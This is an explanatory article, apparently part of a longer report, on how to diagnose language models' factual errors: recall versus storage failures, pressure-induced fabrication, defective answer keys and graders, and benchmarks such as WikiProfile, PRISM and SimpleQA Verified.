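Comparing neutral and pressured prompts separates fabrication from the other three causes but does not distinguish among those three. The minimum set of tests is therefore completion, permission to abstain and the pressure comparison. Rephrasing and cues are still worth including as a check on completion, because a chat-trained model may continue an article plausibly without mentioning the fact.

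The order of the tests matters too. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests a model under pressure only on questions it has already answered correctly in two neutral wordings. A false answer under pressure is then hard to attribute to missing knowledge. But this rule excludes questions on which the model abstains when asked neutrally, so a test battery needs a second group made up of those questions to detect a model that says "I don't know" at first but gives a name when someone insists on one.

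### Different questions or the same fact

Researchers can build such a battery either by writing separate questions for each cause or by testing each fact under all the conditions.

PRISM, the diagnostic benchmark by Wu and colleagues, takes the first approach. It has 9,448 items in 65 tasks, and the researchers tested 24 models on it. The items fall into four groups: 2,078 for missing knowledge, 1,933 for knowledge errors (false or outdated information in the parameters), 2,995 for reasoning errors and 2,442 for failures to follow instructions. PRISM has no group for miscalibration or pressure.

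This design gives a useful profile of a model. GPT-5.2, for example, had an error rate of 5.6% on the missing-knowledge items and 24.7% on the reasoning items. The groups also seem to measure partly different things. Model rankings on knowledge errors correlated at 0.68 with rankings on reasoning, but at only 0.26 with rankings on instructions.

The label is much weaker as a diagnosis of a single error, because it belongs to the question and was assigned before the model answered. Of the missing-knowledge items, 857 come from sets of science, medical and other specialist questions, and a model may well have stored the answers. A wrong answer to one of these could therefore be a recall failure. Wu and colleagues accept that some errors in this group involve existing knowledge that the model does not retrieve.

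The other 1,221 missing-knowledge items are about invented entities, private information and news from March to November 2025. The missing-knowledge label is much more reliable for these items, at least for models trained before the news appeared. But Wu and colleagues use such items to test whether a model can identify what it does not know, so a model may have a low error rate on them because it abstains well rather than because it knows the answers.

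The alternative is to hold the fact constant, as Calderon and colleagues do in their WikiProfile benchmark, which tests each fact with ten tasks. If a model fails to name the band in one task but succeeds in another, the difference must come from the conditions or from chance.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, show why open and multiple-choice questions should test the same facts. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on medical exam questions and then tested their general knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B's score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on multiple-choice exams in other subjects stayed about the same. The difference could reflect recall failure, but the exams covered different facts, so the model might instead have lost more of the trivia. The researchers therefore tested the same trivia facts in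 both formats. Accuracy on the open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

Testing the same fact repeatedly is better for diagnosing individual errors, but it takes more work because every version of a question has to be sound. Calderon and colleagues discarded a fact if any of its questions failed their checks, which reduced about 5,000 candidates to about 2,200. PRISM's invented entities would be useful controls. No model can have stored a fact about a band that does not exist, so any success with cues or multiple choice on such facts measures guessing.

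### Falsehoods learned in training

A falsehood the model learned in training can be classed as missing knowledge or recall failure, but it is worth labeling separately because it produces different test results and needs a different repair.

In the table, a learned falsehood would look like missing knowledge combined with miscalibration. The model fails every wording of the question, and permission to abstain makes no difference, because the model has what looks like a good reason to be confident. The wrong answers help tell the causes apart, because a model that has learned a falsehood should keep giving the same one, while a guessing model's answers tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Adam Kalai's birthday.

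A strong association, like a learned falsehood, can make a model repeat the same wrong answer, so it helps to ask the question in reverse. If the model keeps answering "Arctic Monkeys", a tester can ask where Arctic Monkeys played their first gig. The answer "The Grapes" would suggest that the model knows the band's history and that the word "Boardwalk" in the original question caused the error. "The Boardwalk" would suggest a learned falsehood, though not conclusively, since the same association could work in reverse.

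A wrong answer in PRISM's knowledge-error group doesn't by itself show that the model has stored something false. The group includes 471 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around things people commonly get wrong, and 735 in a category for confusing one entity with another. A model can mix up two people without having stored anything false about either. The group's error rates, which ranged from 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 26.2% for GLM-4, therefore measure how often models fail on questions with tempting wrong answers rather than how many false beliefs they hold.

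The fix is to correct or remove the false text before training, or to train the model on the correction. If developers only add more data, the model may still learn the false claim alongside the true one.

### When the answer key is wrong

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent errors into three groups, and the scheme works equally well for trivia. In a model error, the question and reference answer are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right but the grader marks its answer wrong. In a benchmark error, the question or the reference answer is defective. Only model errors should go on to diagnosis.

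Even careful question sets contain defects. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a set of 4,326 short factual questions, for each of which two people had independently given the same answer. A third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions and disagreed with the reference answer on 5.6% of them. Half of those disagreements came from real faults, such as ambiguous wording or conflicting websites, so OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the set was defective.

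Even a 3% rate of defective questions matters, because the battery examines only the questions a model gets wrong, and the defective ones are concentrated there. The more accurate the model, the larger their share of its apparent errors. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions are defective and that the model is marked wrong on all 30. If it answers half of the sound questions correctly, the defective ones make up 30 of its 515 apparent errors, or about 6%. If it answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, they make up 30 of 127, or about 24%.

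Choosing hard questions probably has the same effect. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut OpenAI's set down to 1,000 questions, and at several steps they preferred questions that three leading models had all got wrong. When they checked sources for the 1,218 remaining questions, they dropped 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. These checks, together with acceptable ranges for numerical answers, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4 with no change to the model.

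An easy way to find suspect reference answers is to look for questions on which many models give the same answer and it differs from the reference. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same non-reference answer, then had an automated checker consult sources. Of 998 flagged questions, 238 (23.8%) had a wrong reference answer. In 653 (65.4%), the reference answer was right and the models shared a mistake. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) warns that agreement among models justifies a review but does not prove that the reference answer is wrong, since models may share gaps in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. Flagged questions with correct reference answers are still worth keeping, because a mistake shared by many models may be a falsehood they learned in training.

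Reference answers can also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2023 question set that still listed China as the world's most populous country when the right answer had become India. They compared the reference answers to time-sensitive questions in five popular sets with current information. Between 24% and 64% of the references were outdated by July 2025. Models gave an up-to-date answer that the old key would have marked wrong on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the set. These figures are approximate because the search system that supplied the current answers was right about 90% of the time.

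An outdated answer key can hide a model's real errors as well as mark correct answers wrong. A model that still answers "China" has old information in its parameters, but an equally old key marks the answer correct. The simplest precaution is to use only facts that do not change, as Calderon and colleagues did. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean question set, includes some facts that can change but states the relevant date in the question.

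### When the grader is wrong

Even with a perfect key, graders make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared human judgements with *exact match*, which accepts an answer only if it has the same wording as a listed reference. Exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of 26 wrong ones.

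A re-examination of answers from EVOUNA, a collection already labelled using reference answers, found that about 30% of the answers labelled wrong were factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled right were wrong. Anyone diagnosing the answers labelled wrong would be looking for the causes of errors in many answers that were correct.

Worse, a strict grader can create the patterns that the battery relies on. Suppose the model answers the open question with "the Gallagher brothers' group" and the grader rejects it. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks "Oasis" and the grader accepts it. The model now appears to fail the open question but pass the multiple-choice one, which is the pattern for recall failure. If the model was confident in the rejected answer, it also looks miscalibrated.

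Language models grade answers better than exact match does, but they can still mark a correct answer wrong if it is missing from the reference list. In Feng and colleagues' test, three such graders withheld 16% to 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved. The researchers' own grader accepts anything that matches a reference and checks the rest against evidence from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards evidence that supports it. This grader withheld only 8% of the credit, although it gave wrong answers slightly more credit than the strictest of the three did. That seems a good trade for a diagnostic battery, at least for rechecking answers that a first grader has rejected.

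Abstentions also need clear rules, because one column of the table depends on them. Haas and colleagues had a grader mark each response ten times, then examined the responses with the least consistent marks. These included answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information does not exist, and soft refusals. Under their revised rules, the grader considers only the part of a response that answers the question. A response that lists several candidates must settle on one, or it counts as not attempted. "Possibly Arctic Monkeys" still counts as a wrong answer, while "Arctic Monkeys or Oasis, I'm not sure which" counts as not attempted.

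### Right answer, wrong form

Grading by exact match can make a format problem look like recall failure. In Chen and colleagues' matched comparison, open answers got much worse after fine-tuning and multiple-choice answers did not, which suggested recall failure. Because they had graded by exact match, they then read the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 trivia questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned one had apparently missed. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was format or verbosity. The medical training had taught the model to choose an option and explain it, so it might begin with the right answer to a trivia question and then add an explanation. A second model labelled the cases independently and agreed on 97.3% of them.

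With four worked examples in the prompt, the model got 270 of the 300 questions (90.0%) right. Only about 232 had been format or verbosity mismatches, so the examples must have corrected at least 38 other errors. Some of those may have been recall failures, and others may have been correct answers that exact match had rejected for their wording, a category the researchers counted separately.

The 77.3% should not be taken as typical of factual errors in general, because the model had answered these questions correctly before fine-tuning and the grading was strict. But the study shows how far a change of style can distort a score. Qwen2.5 3B's score fell from 30.6% to 1.0% by exact match, and from 39.1 to 13.6 on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

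Chen and colleagues treat these mismatches as a kind of failure to access facts. For diagnosis, it is better to separate them from recall failures, because a model that writes "Oasis" and then adds irrelevant text has recalled the fact. Before concluding anything about what the model knows, testers should read a sample of the apparent errors and ask the failed questions again with a few examples of the desired format.

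### Setting the baseline

Every comparison in the table starts from the model's performance on the plain closed-book question, so that measurement has to be reliable, and one answer per question is not enough. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and calculated the share correct as c/(c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. If the correct answer is "Oasis" and the eight samples are "Arctic Monkeys" six times, "Oasis" once and "I don't know" once, the model scores 1/7. The formula leaves out abstentions, so researchers should record them separately.

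The settings should stay the same across conditions. When the same fact is tested under two conditions, a change in temperature could produce a difference by itself. So could thinking, which should be off in the baseline and switched on only as a separate test. Wu and colleagues chose the settings that performed best, which for closed-ended tasks were a temperature of 0.8 for knowledge and 0.4 for reasoning. That is reasonable for a benchmark that scores each group separately, but not for this kind of comparison. Tests that need an earlier conversation should each restart from the same saved copy of it, as they do in *Knowledge After Collapse*.

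The tests also need a fixed instruction about abstaining, because models differ widely in how often they decline to answer without one. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI reports that in its own runs of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time when given only the question. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

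Asking a model for its best guess is a good way to find its candidate answer, but it is a poor neutral condition because it encourages the guessing that the pressure test is meant to detect. A test battery therefore needs two baselines, one that asks for a best guess and one that permits "I don't know" as an answer.

Groups of questions should match in popularity and answer type. In the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points for storage, but often more than 25 points for recall. If the pressured questions were about more obscure bands than the neutral ones, errors caused by obscurity could be mistaken for an effect of pressure. Using the same facts in both conditions solves this, but separate groups of questions, such as invented controls, still need matching. Answer type matters because a year is easier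 to get nearly right than a name, and some types of answer are easier to guess. Near-duplicate questions can also distort the results. The original SimpleQA, for example, had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options should be the same type as the right one, and the order of the options should vary. Calderon and colleagues shuffled four options across eight samples so that the right answer appeared in each position twice, which keeps a bias toward option A from being mistaken for knowledge.

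Finally, the model must have no access to search or other tools. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools answer nearly every question on SimpleQA Verified correctly, so a search tool left on by accident would hide the errors the battery is meant to explain. Published questions carry a similar risk because they may be in the training data. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct. A model that has memorised a published question may answer it correctly but fail a rephrased version. This would look like a recall failure, even if the model had only ever learned the answer to the published wording.

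## Testing whether a missed fact is stored

When a model answers "Arctic Monkeys" to the Boardwalk question, a tester needs to find out whether the model's parameters hold the right answer. Reading facts from activations requires access that companies rarely give outsiders, so Calderon and colleagues use the completion test instead. If the model supplies the missing words, they conclude that the fact is stored. If it still can't answer ordinary questions about the fact, they attribute the error to a failure of recall.

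### How the method works

In this scheme, a fact connects two things that a Wikipedia article mentions one after the other. For example, an article about Oasis names the band before the Boardwalk, the club where they played their first gig. A *direct* question therefore asks where Oasis played their first gig, and a *reverse* question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

Two tasks test whether a model has stored a fact. In the completion task, the model continues an article from a point such as "Oasis played their first gig at". The contextual question task keeps the earlier part of the article but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" The question stops a chat-trained model from continuing the article without naming the venue. Both tasks run with thinking switched off, since a model that reasons could work out the answer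 from other facts.

Four closed-book questions, two direct and two reverse, then test what the paper calls knowledge. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other sounds more like something a person would ask. The model answers all four without thinking, then again with thinking.

The researchers grade each question as described earlier, drawing eight answers and calculating g = c/(c + i) from the correct and incorrect ones. They leave out partly correct answers as well as abstentions, so three correct answers, one incorrect, two partly correct and two abstentions give a grade of 3/4. The model passes a question if g is above 0.5. The two definitions are then:

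- The model has *stored* a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage tasks.
- The model *knows* a fact if it passes all four closed-book questions.

Eight answers per question are enough to estimate the share of facts that a model passes, with an error of about half a percentage point or less. They are less reliable for a single fact. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly will fail to get a majority of eight attempts right about 41% of the time, so anyone diagnosing individual errors should draw more answers in borderline cases.

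The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | How the Oasis fact could fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no | The model names the club when asked about the band, and the band when asked about the club |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | It answers "Arctic Monkeys" at once, but "Oasis" after thinking |
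| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | It completes the article with "the Boardwalk", but answers "Arctic Monkeys" even after thinking |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | It completes the article with another club and answers "Arctic Monkeys" |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | It can't complete the article, but works out the answer from what it knows about Manchester's clubs and bands |

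For every model, less than 0.5% of cases were facts that the model got right without thinking but had apparently not stored. Calderon and colleagues attribute these cases to chance or grading errors and leave them out.

"Encoding failure" means the same as "missing knowledge." The "recall failure" profile covers only some recall failures, because it excludes facts that the model can recall by thinking. With thinking off, the model also gets those facts wrong despite having stored them. The model has to pass all four questions, so if it keeps answering "Arctic Monkeys" to one of them, the Oasis fact counts as unknown even if the other three answers are right.

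### WikiProfile

WikiProfile, the benchmark that Calderon and colleagues built for this purpose, contains 2,150 facts. Each fact comes with the two storage tasks, the four closed-book questions and a multiple-choice version of each question.

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, wrote the questions and searched the web for rival answers. The text before the answer, 116 words long on average, had to point to one answer without making it obvious. The instructions gave "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa" as an example to reject, because someone who knows nothing about Airlink can still supply the country. Reverse questions were the hardest to get right. A check that the direct and reverse versions made a valid, non-trivial pair removed 31.5% of the facts that had reached that stage.

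The researchers then reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty. They also found three faulty facts in a sample of 50 that three of the four models had got wrong. Bad questions may therefore still account for a small part of what looks like recall failure.

They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI: the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and four sizes of Gemma 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the models' answers, about 4.5 million in total. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.

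### What the models had stored

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
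| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But GPT-5 had stored 34% of the facts without being able to recall them directly, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. Even with thinking, they missed 12% and 11%. If these labels are right, more training on the same facts would help neither model much.

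The Gemma 3 results are harder to interpret, but size seems to have helped with both storage and direct recall. Encoding failures become much rarer as the models grow, and direct recall of stored facts rises from about 6% in the smallest model to 24%, 37% and then 47% in the largest. Even the largest model still can't directly recall more than half of the facts it has stored. The share of all facts that are stored but can't be directly recalled also rises, from about 14% to 40%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access to it, but the larger models also have far more stored facts that they could fail to recall.

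### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues found two conditions in which recall was especially poor. One was rarity, which they measured roughly by Wikipedia page views. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the stored facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, and thinking reduced this gap from 21 points to 12.5. In ten of the 13 models, popularity made a much larger difference to recall than to storage. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had often not stored the rare facts.

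The other condition was whether the question was direct or reverse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and both reverse questions for 74%. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better on the direct questions. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40% to 50% of their unknown facts. With thinking, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from nine points to two.

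The gap disappeared in multiple choice, where nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model that hasn't stored the reverse connection should do badly in either format, so they classify the reversal curse as a problem of recall.

### Any of two, all of four

The test for storage is deliberately easier to pass than the test for knowledge. One success in a favourable setting is enough to show that a model stores a fact, while a model that knows the fact should produce it however someone asks. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a blog post about the research, points out that this difference in rules creates a gap between storage and knowledge by itself.

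A hypothetical model has a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others and whether or not the question comes with an article. It fails both storage tasks for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of facts, so it counts as having stored 99%. It passes all four closed-book questions for 0.9⁴ = 66% of facts. A third of the facts therefore look like recall failures, about the same share as for GPT-5 without thinking, although the model is just as good at the closed-book questions as at the storage tasks. If storage required passing both tasks and knowledge required passing at least one of the four questions, the same model would appear to have stored 81% of the facts and to know 99.99% of them.

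Real answers are not independent, since a model that gets one question about a fact right will probably get the others right too. The stronger that correlation is, the less the rules matter, and if a model always got either all the questions about a fact right or all of them wrong, the rules would create no gap. GPT-5's recall failures may therefore still be real, but the calculation shows that the size of the gap between storage and knowledge is poor evidence of how much trouble the model has with recall.

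*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* argues that the pattern is more trustworthy than the size, because popularity should affect storage and recall equally if the gap came only from the rules. That reasoning is wrong, since the storage rule compresses differences near the top of the scale and the knowledge rule magnifies them. The table shows what would happen if the storage tasks and closed-book questions were equally hard for Gemini 3 Pro and its answers were independent.

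| Facts | Stored, as measured | Pass rate per question that would produce this | Recalled, as predicted from that pass rate | Recalled, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 99.5% | 93% | 75% | 84.6% |
| Rare | 94.5% | 77% | 34% | 63.3% |

The rules alone could turn a five-point gap in storage into a gap of about 40 points in recall, nearly twice what Calderon and colleagues measured. Their results show that models do worse on rare facts, but comparing the two gaps can't establish that recall is the problem.

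Calderon and colleagues ran several robustness checks, most of which do not address this problem. When they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to as high as 0.99, the strongest models still appeared to have stored nearly all the facts. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the storage results. But the stricter mark applied to both the storage tasks and the closed-book questions, so a fact still needed one pass to count as stored and four to count as known.

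They also compared the two phrasings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences. These tests compared overall pass rates, which can match even when the model passes on different facts in each phrasing. If a model passes 80% of facts in each phrasing, the share it passes in both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. So phrasing might not affect the average but still make many individual facts look like recall failures.

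The difference between direct and reverse questions is more reliable, because the model has to answer two out of two questions correctly in both directions. Limiting the comparison to stored facts could favour the direct questions, which have the same answers as the storage tasks. But reverse questions remained substantially harder when the researchers included all facts, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

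Question direction also accounts for much of the failure rate. GPT-5 met the all-of-four rule for about 65% of its stored facts, leaving 35% as failures of direct recall. If it had needed to pass only the two direct questions, which have the same answer as the storage tasks, the failure rate would have been 17%.

The fairest test of recall would compare one question with one other question. WikiProfile already contains a suitable pair, since the contextual question is essentially the direct question preceded by part of the article. If a model passes the contextual question and fails the direct one much more often than the reverse, the article must be causing the difference.

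### One stored fact or two?

Calling the reversal curse a recall failure assumes that the model stores "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and "the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk was Oasis" as a single fact. Controlled experiments give some reason to doubt this.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" and then asked who directed the film. Models trained only to predict the next word got almost none of these reverse questions right. Other models did better after training that sometimes hid the name and made them fill it in. On the invented celebrities, a version of Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0% and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, scored 86.4%. Both scored zero when the training never hid the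 name.

The researchers also compared the models' activations for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a probe found no consistent relationship for converting one into the other. They concluded that the models had probably stored the two directions as separate entries. On that view, a model that has learned only the entry leading from Oasis to the Boardwalk has no entry leading from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

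*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports another controlled study that suggests reversal failures depend on the order of the training text. When the training data included both orders, models answered forward and reverse questions almost equally well.

A model can answer a reverse multiple-choice question correctly without having stored the reverse connection. If "Oasis" is one of the four options, the model can use the forward connection, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, to confirm the answer. Thinking could help in the same way, by bringing up several bands for the model to check.

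These experiments used small models and invented facts, and the probe could detect only simple, linear relationships. Web pages often state real facts in both orders, so a large model may well have stored both. The storage tasks in WikiProfile can't confirm this because they test only the forward direction. Calderon and colleagues did not write contextual versions of the reverse questions because the article usually reveals the answer, often in its title.

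For the "Arctic Monkeys" error, a tester would want a text about the Boardwalk that has not yet mentioned Oasis. If the model completes it with "Oasis", the case for a recall failure is strong. If the model can complete only the article about the band, it is best described as having stored the fact in one direction, and training it on text that states the fact in the other order might repair the error better than a new prompt.

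### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and only about 5% to 20% of the facts it had not stored. Models without this training that were told to reason step by step recovered a smaller share of the stored facts, which works out to about a third for GPT-4.1 and a fifth for Gemma 3 27B.

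Calderon and colleagues take the difference between stored and unstored facts as evidence that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have stored. They acknowledge that inference could partly explain the difference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

The all-of-four rule offers another explanation. A stored fact may count as unknown because the model failed one question, while the model has probably failed all four questions about a fact it couldn't complete even when given an article. Suppose that thinking fixes any failed question 60% of the time, whether or not the fact is stored. It would then recover 60% of the facts with one failed question, but only 0.6⁴ = 13% of the facts with four. Those figures fall within the ranges that Calderon and colleagues observed. Comparing stored and unstored facts with the same number of failed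 questions would remove this problem.

The best models also leave very few facts unstored. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them. When thinking corrects a single error, that is useful evidence that the fact was stored, but weaker evidence than the gap between 65% and 5% suggests.

### Help from the article

The article in a storage task is included because it resembles the model's training text, but it also contains information that can help the model guess the answer. If the article says that a band formed in Manchester in 1991, relatively few clubs are plausible places for its first gig, and a model might name the best-known one without having stored the fact. Drawing eight answers protects against lucky guesses, but a model that infers the right club every time will still get a perfect grade. Switching off thinking prevents long chains of reasoning, though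 a model can still make a simple association.

The smallest Gemma model passed the storage tests for only 14% of the facts, so the articles evidently don't give most answers away. The screening for obvious answers must have helped. But a stronger model could be much better at guessing. Testers can estimate how often it guesses correctly by giving it similar articles about events that happened after its training ended, since it can't have stored those facts. If it completes 10% of those articles correctly, some of its successes on older facts are probably guesses too.

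The high storage rates also depend on the choice of Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues chose it because it is a standard source of training text, so even small models would have a chance of storing its facts. Even the "rare" facts appear in the opening paragraph of an encyclopedia article. Facts from a company's internal records, or the line-up of a local band with no Wikipedia page, could produce very different results. Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise beyond Wikipedia, or to facts that require combining several pieces of information.

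It is also unclear how well the percentages describe newer models. Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary of the work still covered the same 13 models, the most recent being GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 family. Nobody appears to have published WikiProfile results for later models, or for any of Anthropic's. *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the closest independent follow-up, tested 16 open models with first-token cues and also found that they could complete many answers they had missed. Repeating the full WikiProfile test on a leading model would cost about $500, or less with fewer answers per question or without the multiple-choice versions.

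### When a model fails every test

Passing either storage test is evidence that the fact is stored, but failing both doesn't prove that it is absent. The article might have been a poor cue, or the model might have learned the fact from a different text. Calderon and colleagues accept that some facts in the "inference without encoding" profile may be stored but missed by their tasks.

A different prompt can bring out a fact that earlier prompts missed, but a genuine success still counts however many other prompts fail. Kim and colleagues count knowledge as accessible if any equivalent wording produces the right answer, so they treat their rate of apparently inaccessible knowledge as an upper limit. They add that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model truly knows something. Similarly, adding a third storage task could only reduce the number of encoding failures, though it would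 also give the model another chance to guess correctly.

A model may also store the right answer but give it a low probability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes models that produced some correct answers only rarely. Reinforcement learning rewarded these answers when they occurred, and made many of them reliable without supplying new facts. In WikiProfile, a model with a 5% chance of naming the right club would get all eight answers wrong about two-thirds of the time. If it named the right club once, its grade would still be only 1/8, well below the pass mark.

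Drawing hundreds of answers would show whether a model names the Boardwalk 5% of the time when asked where Oasis made their debut, but it might guess that club equally often for any Manchester band. A tester can check by asking the same question about other bands from the city. If the model names the Boardwalk much more often for Oasis than for similar bands that made their debuts elsewhere, it has probably stored some trace of the fact. If the rates are the same, missing knowledge remains the better working diagnosis.

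## Using rephrasing, cues and reasoning to test recall

The completion test needs a text that leads up to the missing fact, and testers don't always have one. They can also make the failed question easier to answer by rephrasing it, supplying the first token of the answer, or letting the model reason before it replies. Rephrasing adds no information, the first token gives away part of the answer, and reasoning lets the model add any amount of its own material. Each method can bring out a stored fact, but it can also produce a right answer when the model hasn't stored the fact.

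### Asking in other words

Kim and colleagues use rephrasing to separate semantic illusions from confabulations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that Noah took the animals.

The tester takes a question the model has answered wrongly and asks it again under many conditions. Each condition combines a paraphrase, an instruction and a sampling setting. Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases, three instructions (such as one asking for a concise answer without explanation) and five sampling settings, giving 450 conditions per question. In a second version, they added an instruction allowing the model to say "I don't know".

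Let c₀ be the original prompt, V the set of other conditions, and r(c) the model's response under condition c. Every response is either correct, an expression of uncertainty, or a wrong answer without any expressed doubt. If r(c₀) is wrong or uncertain, the question gets one of three labels:

- *Semantic illusion*: r(c) is correct for at least one condition in V.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: r(c) is never correct, and it expresses uncertainty for c₀ or at least one condition in V.
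- *Confabulation*: r(c) is a wrong answer without expressed doubt for c₀ and every condition in V.

The paraphrases must not contain hints. "Name the band whose first gig was at the Boardwalk" is acceptable, but "Which Manchester band first played at the Boardwalk?" adds a clue. Asking where Oasis played their first gig is not a paraphrase, because it names the answer. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not, on average, make the right answer more probable than the original question did.

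Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were tested on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table shows how the labels divide the errors when the set includes ten paraphrases. For seven uncertainty-based methods, it also shows how many of the errors they flagged were then corrected by the same methods.

| Label | Share of errors | Share when "I don't know" is allowed | Corrected | Corrected when "I don't know" is allowed |
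|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Letting a model say "I don't know" hardly affects the semantic illusions, but it turns nearly all the confabulations into expressed uncertainty. However, a single admission of doubt is enough for that label, so a model could answer "Arctic Monkeys" under every condition but one and still count as uncertain.

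The labels predict which errors are easy to correct. This isn't true by definition, because the methods were given only the original question and some don't use paraphrases. But a model that sometimes produces the right answer by chance is also easier to correct than one that never does, so the difference in ease of correction doesn't prove that the model had stored the facts behind its semantic illusions.

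### Enough paraphrases, and too many

Labels from about ten paraphrases largely matched those from all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The sampling settings mattered less. Llama's responses were worded identically in only 34% of comparisons between conditions, but the labels agreed in 85%. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using about ten variants with greedy decoding or a low temperature, and plotting how the labels change as the number of variants grows.

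A model that fails a question on all ten attempts can still answer it correctly on an eleventh, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as only an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting can't reach.

A correct answer to one paraphrase doesn't show that the model has stored the fact, either. For half of the semantic illusions, the model answered correctly under no more than about five of the 30 paraphrases for Gemma, and about four for Llama. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. If a model without the fact has a probability g of guessing it on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per attempt, the model passes 40% of the time with ten attempts and 79% with 30. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, so the true rates should be lower, but each added paraphrase still gives the model another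 chance to guess correctly. The share of confabulations can therefore understate how much knowledge is missing, since some missing facts will be classed as semantic illusions.

The original question should also be asked more than once. If the model gives the correct answer, "Oasis", 60% of the time regardless of wording, it will fail the original question 40% of the time and then almost certainly pass at least one of several paraphrases. The error would then be labelled a "semantic illusion" even though the wording made no difference. Changing the instruction can also mislead, because it may correct only the form of an answer, as it did for most of the apparent errors that Chen and colleagues examined.

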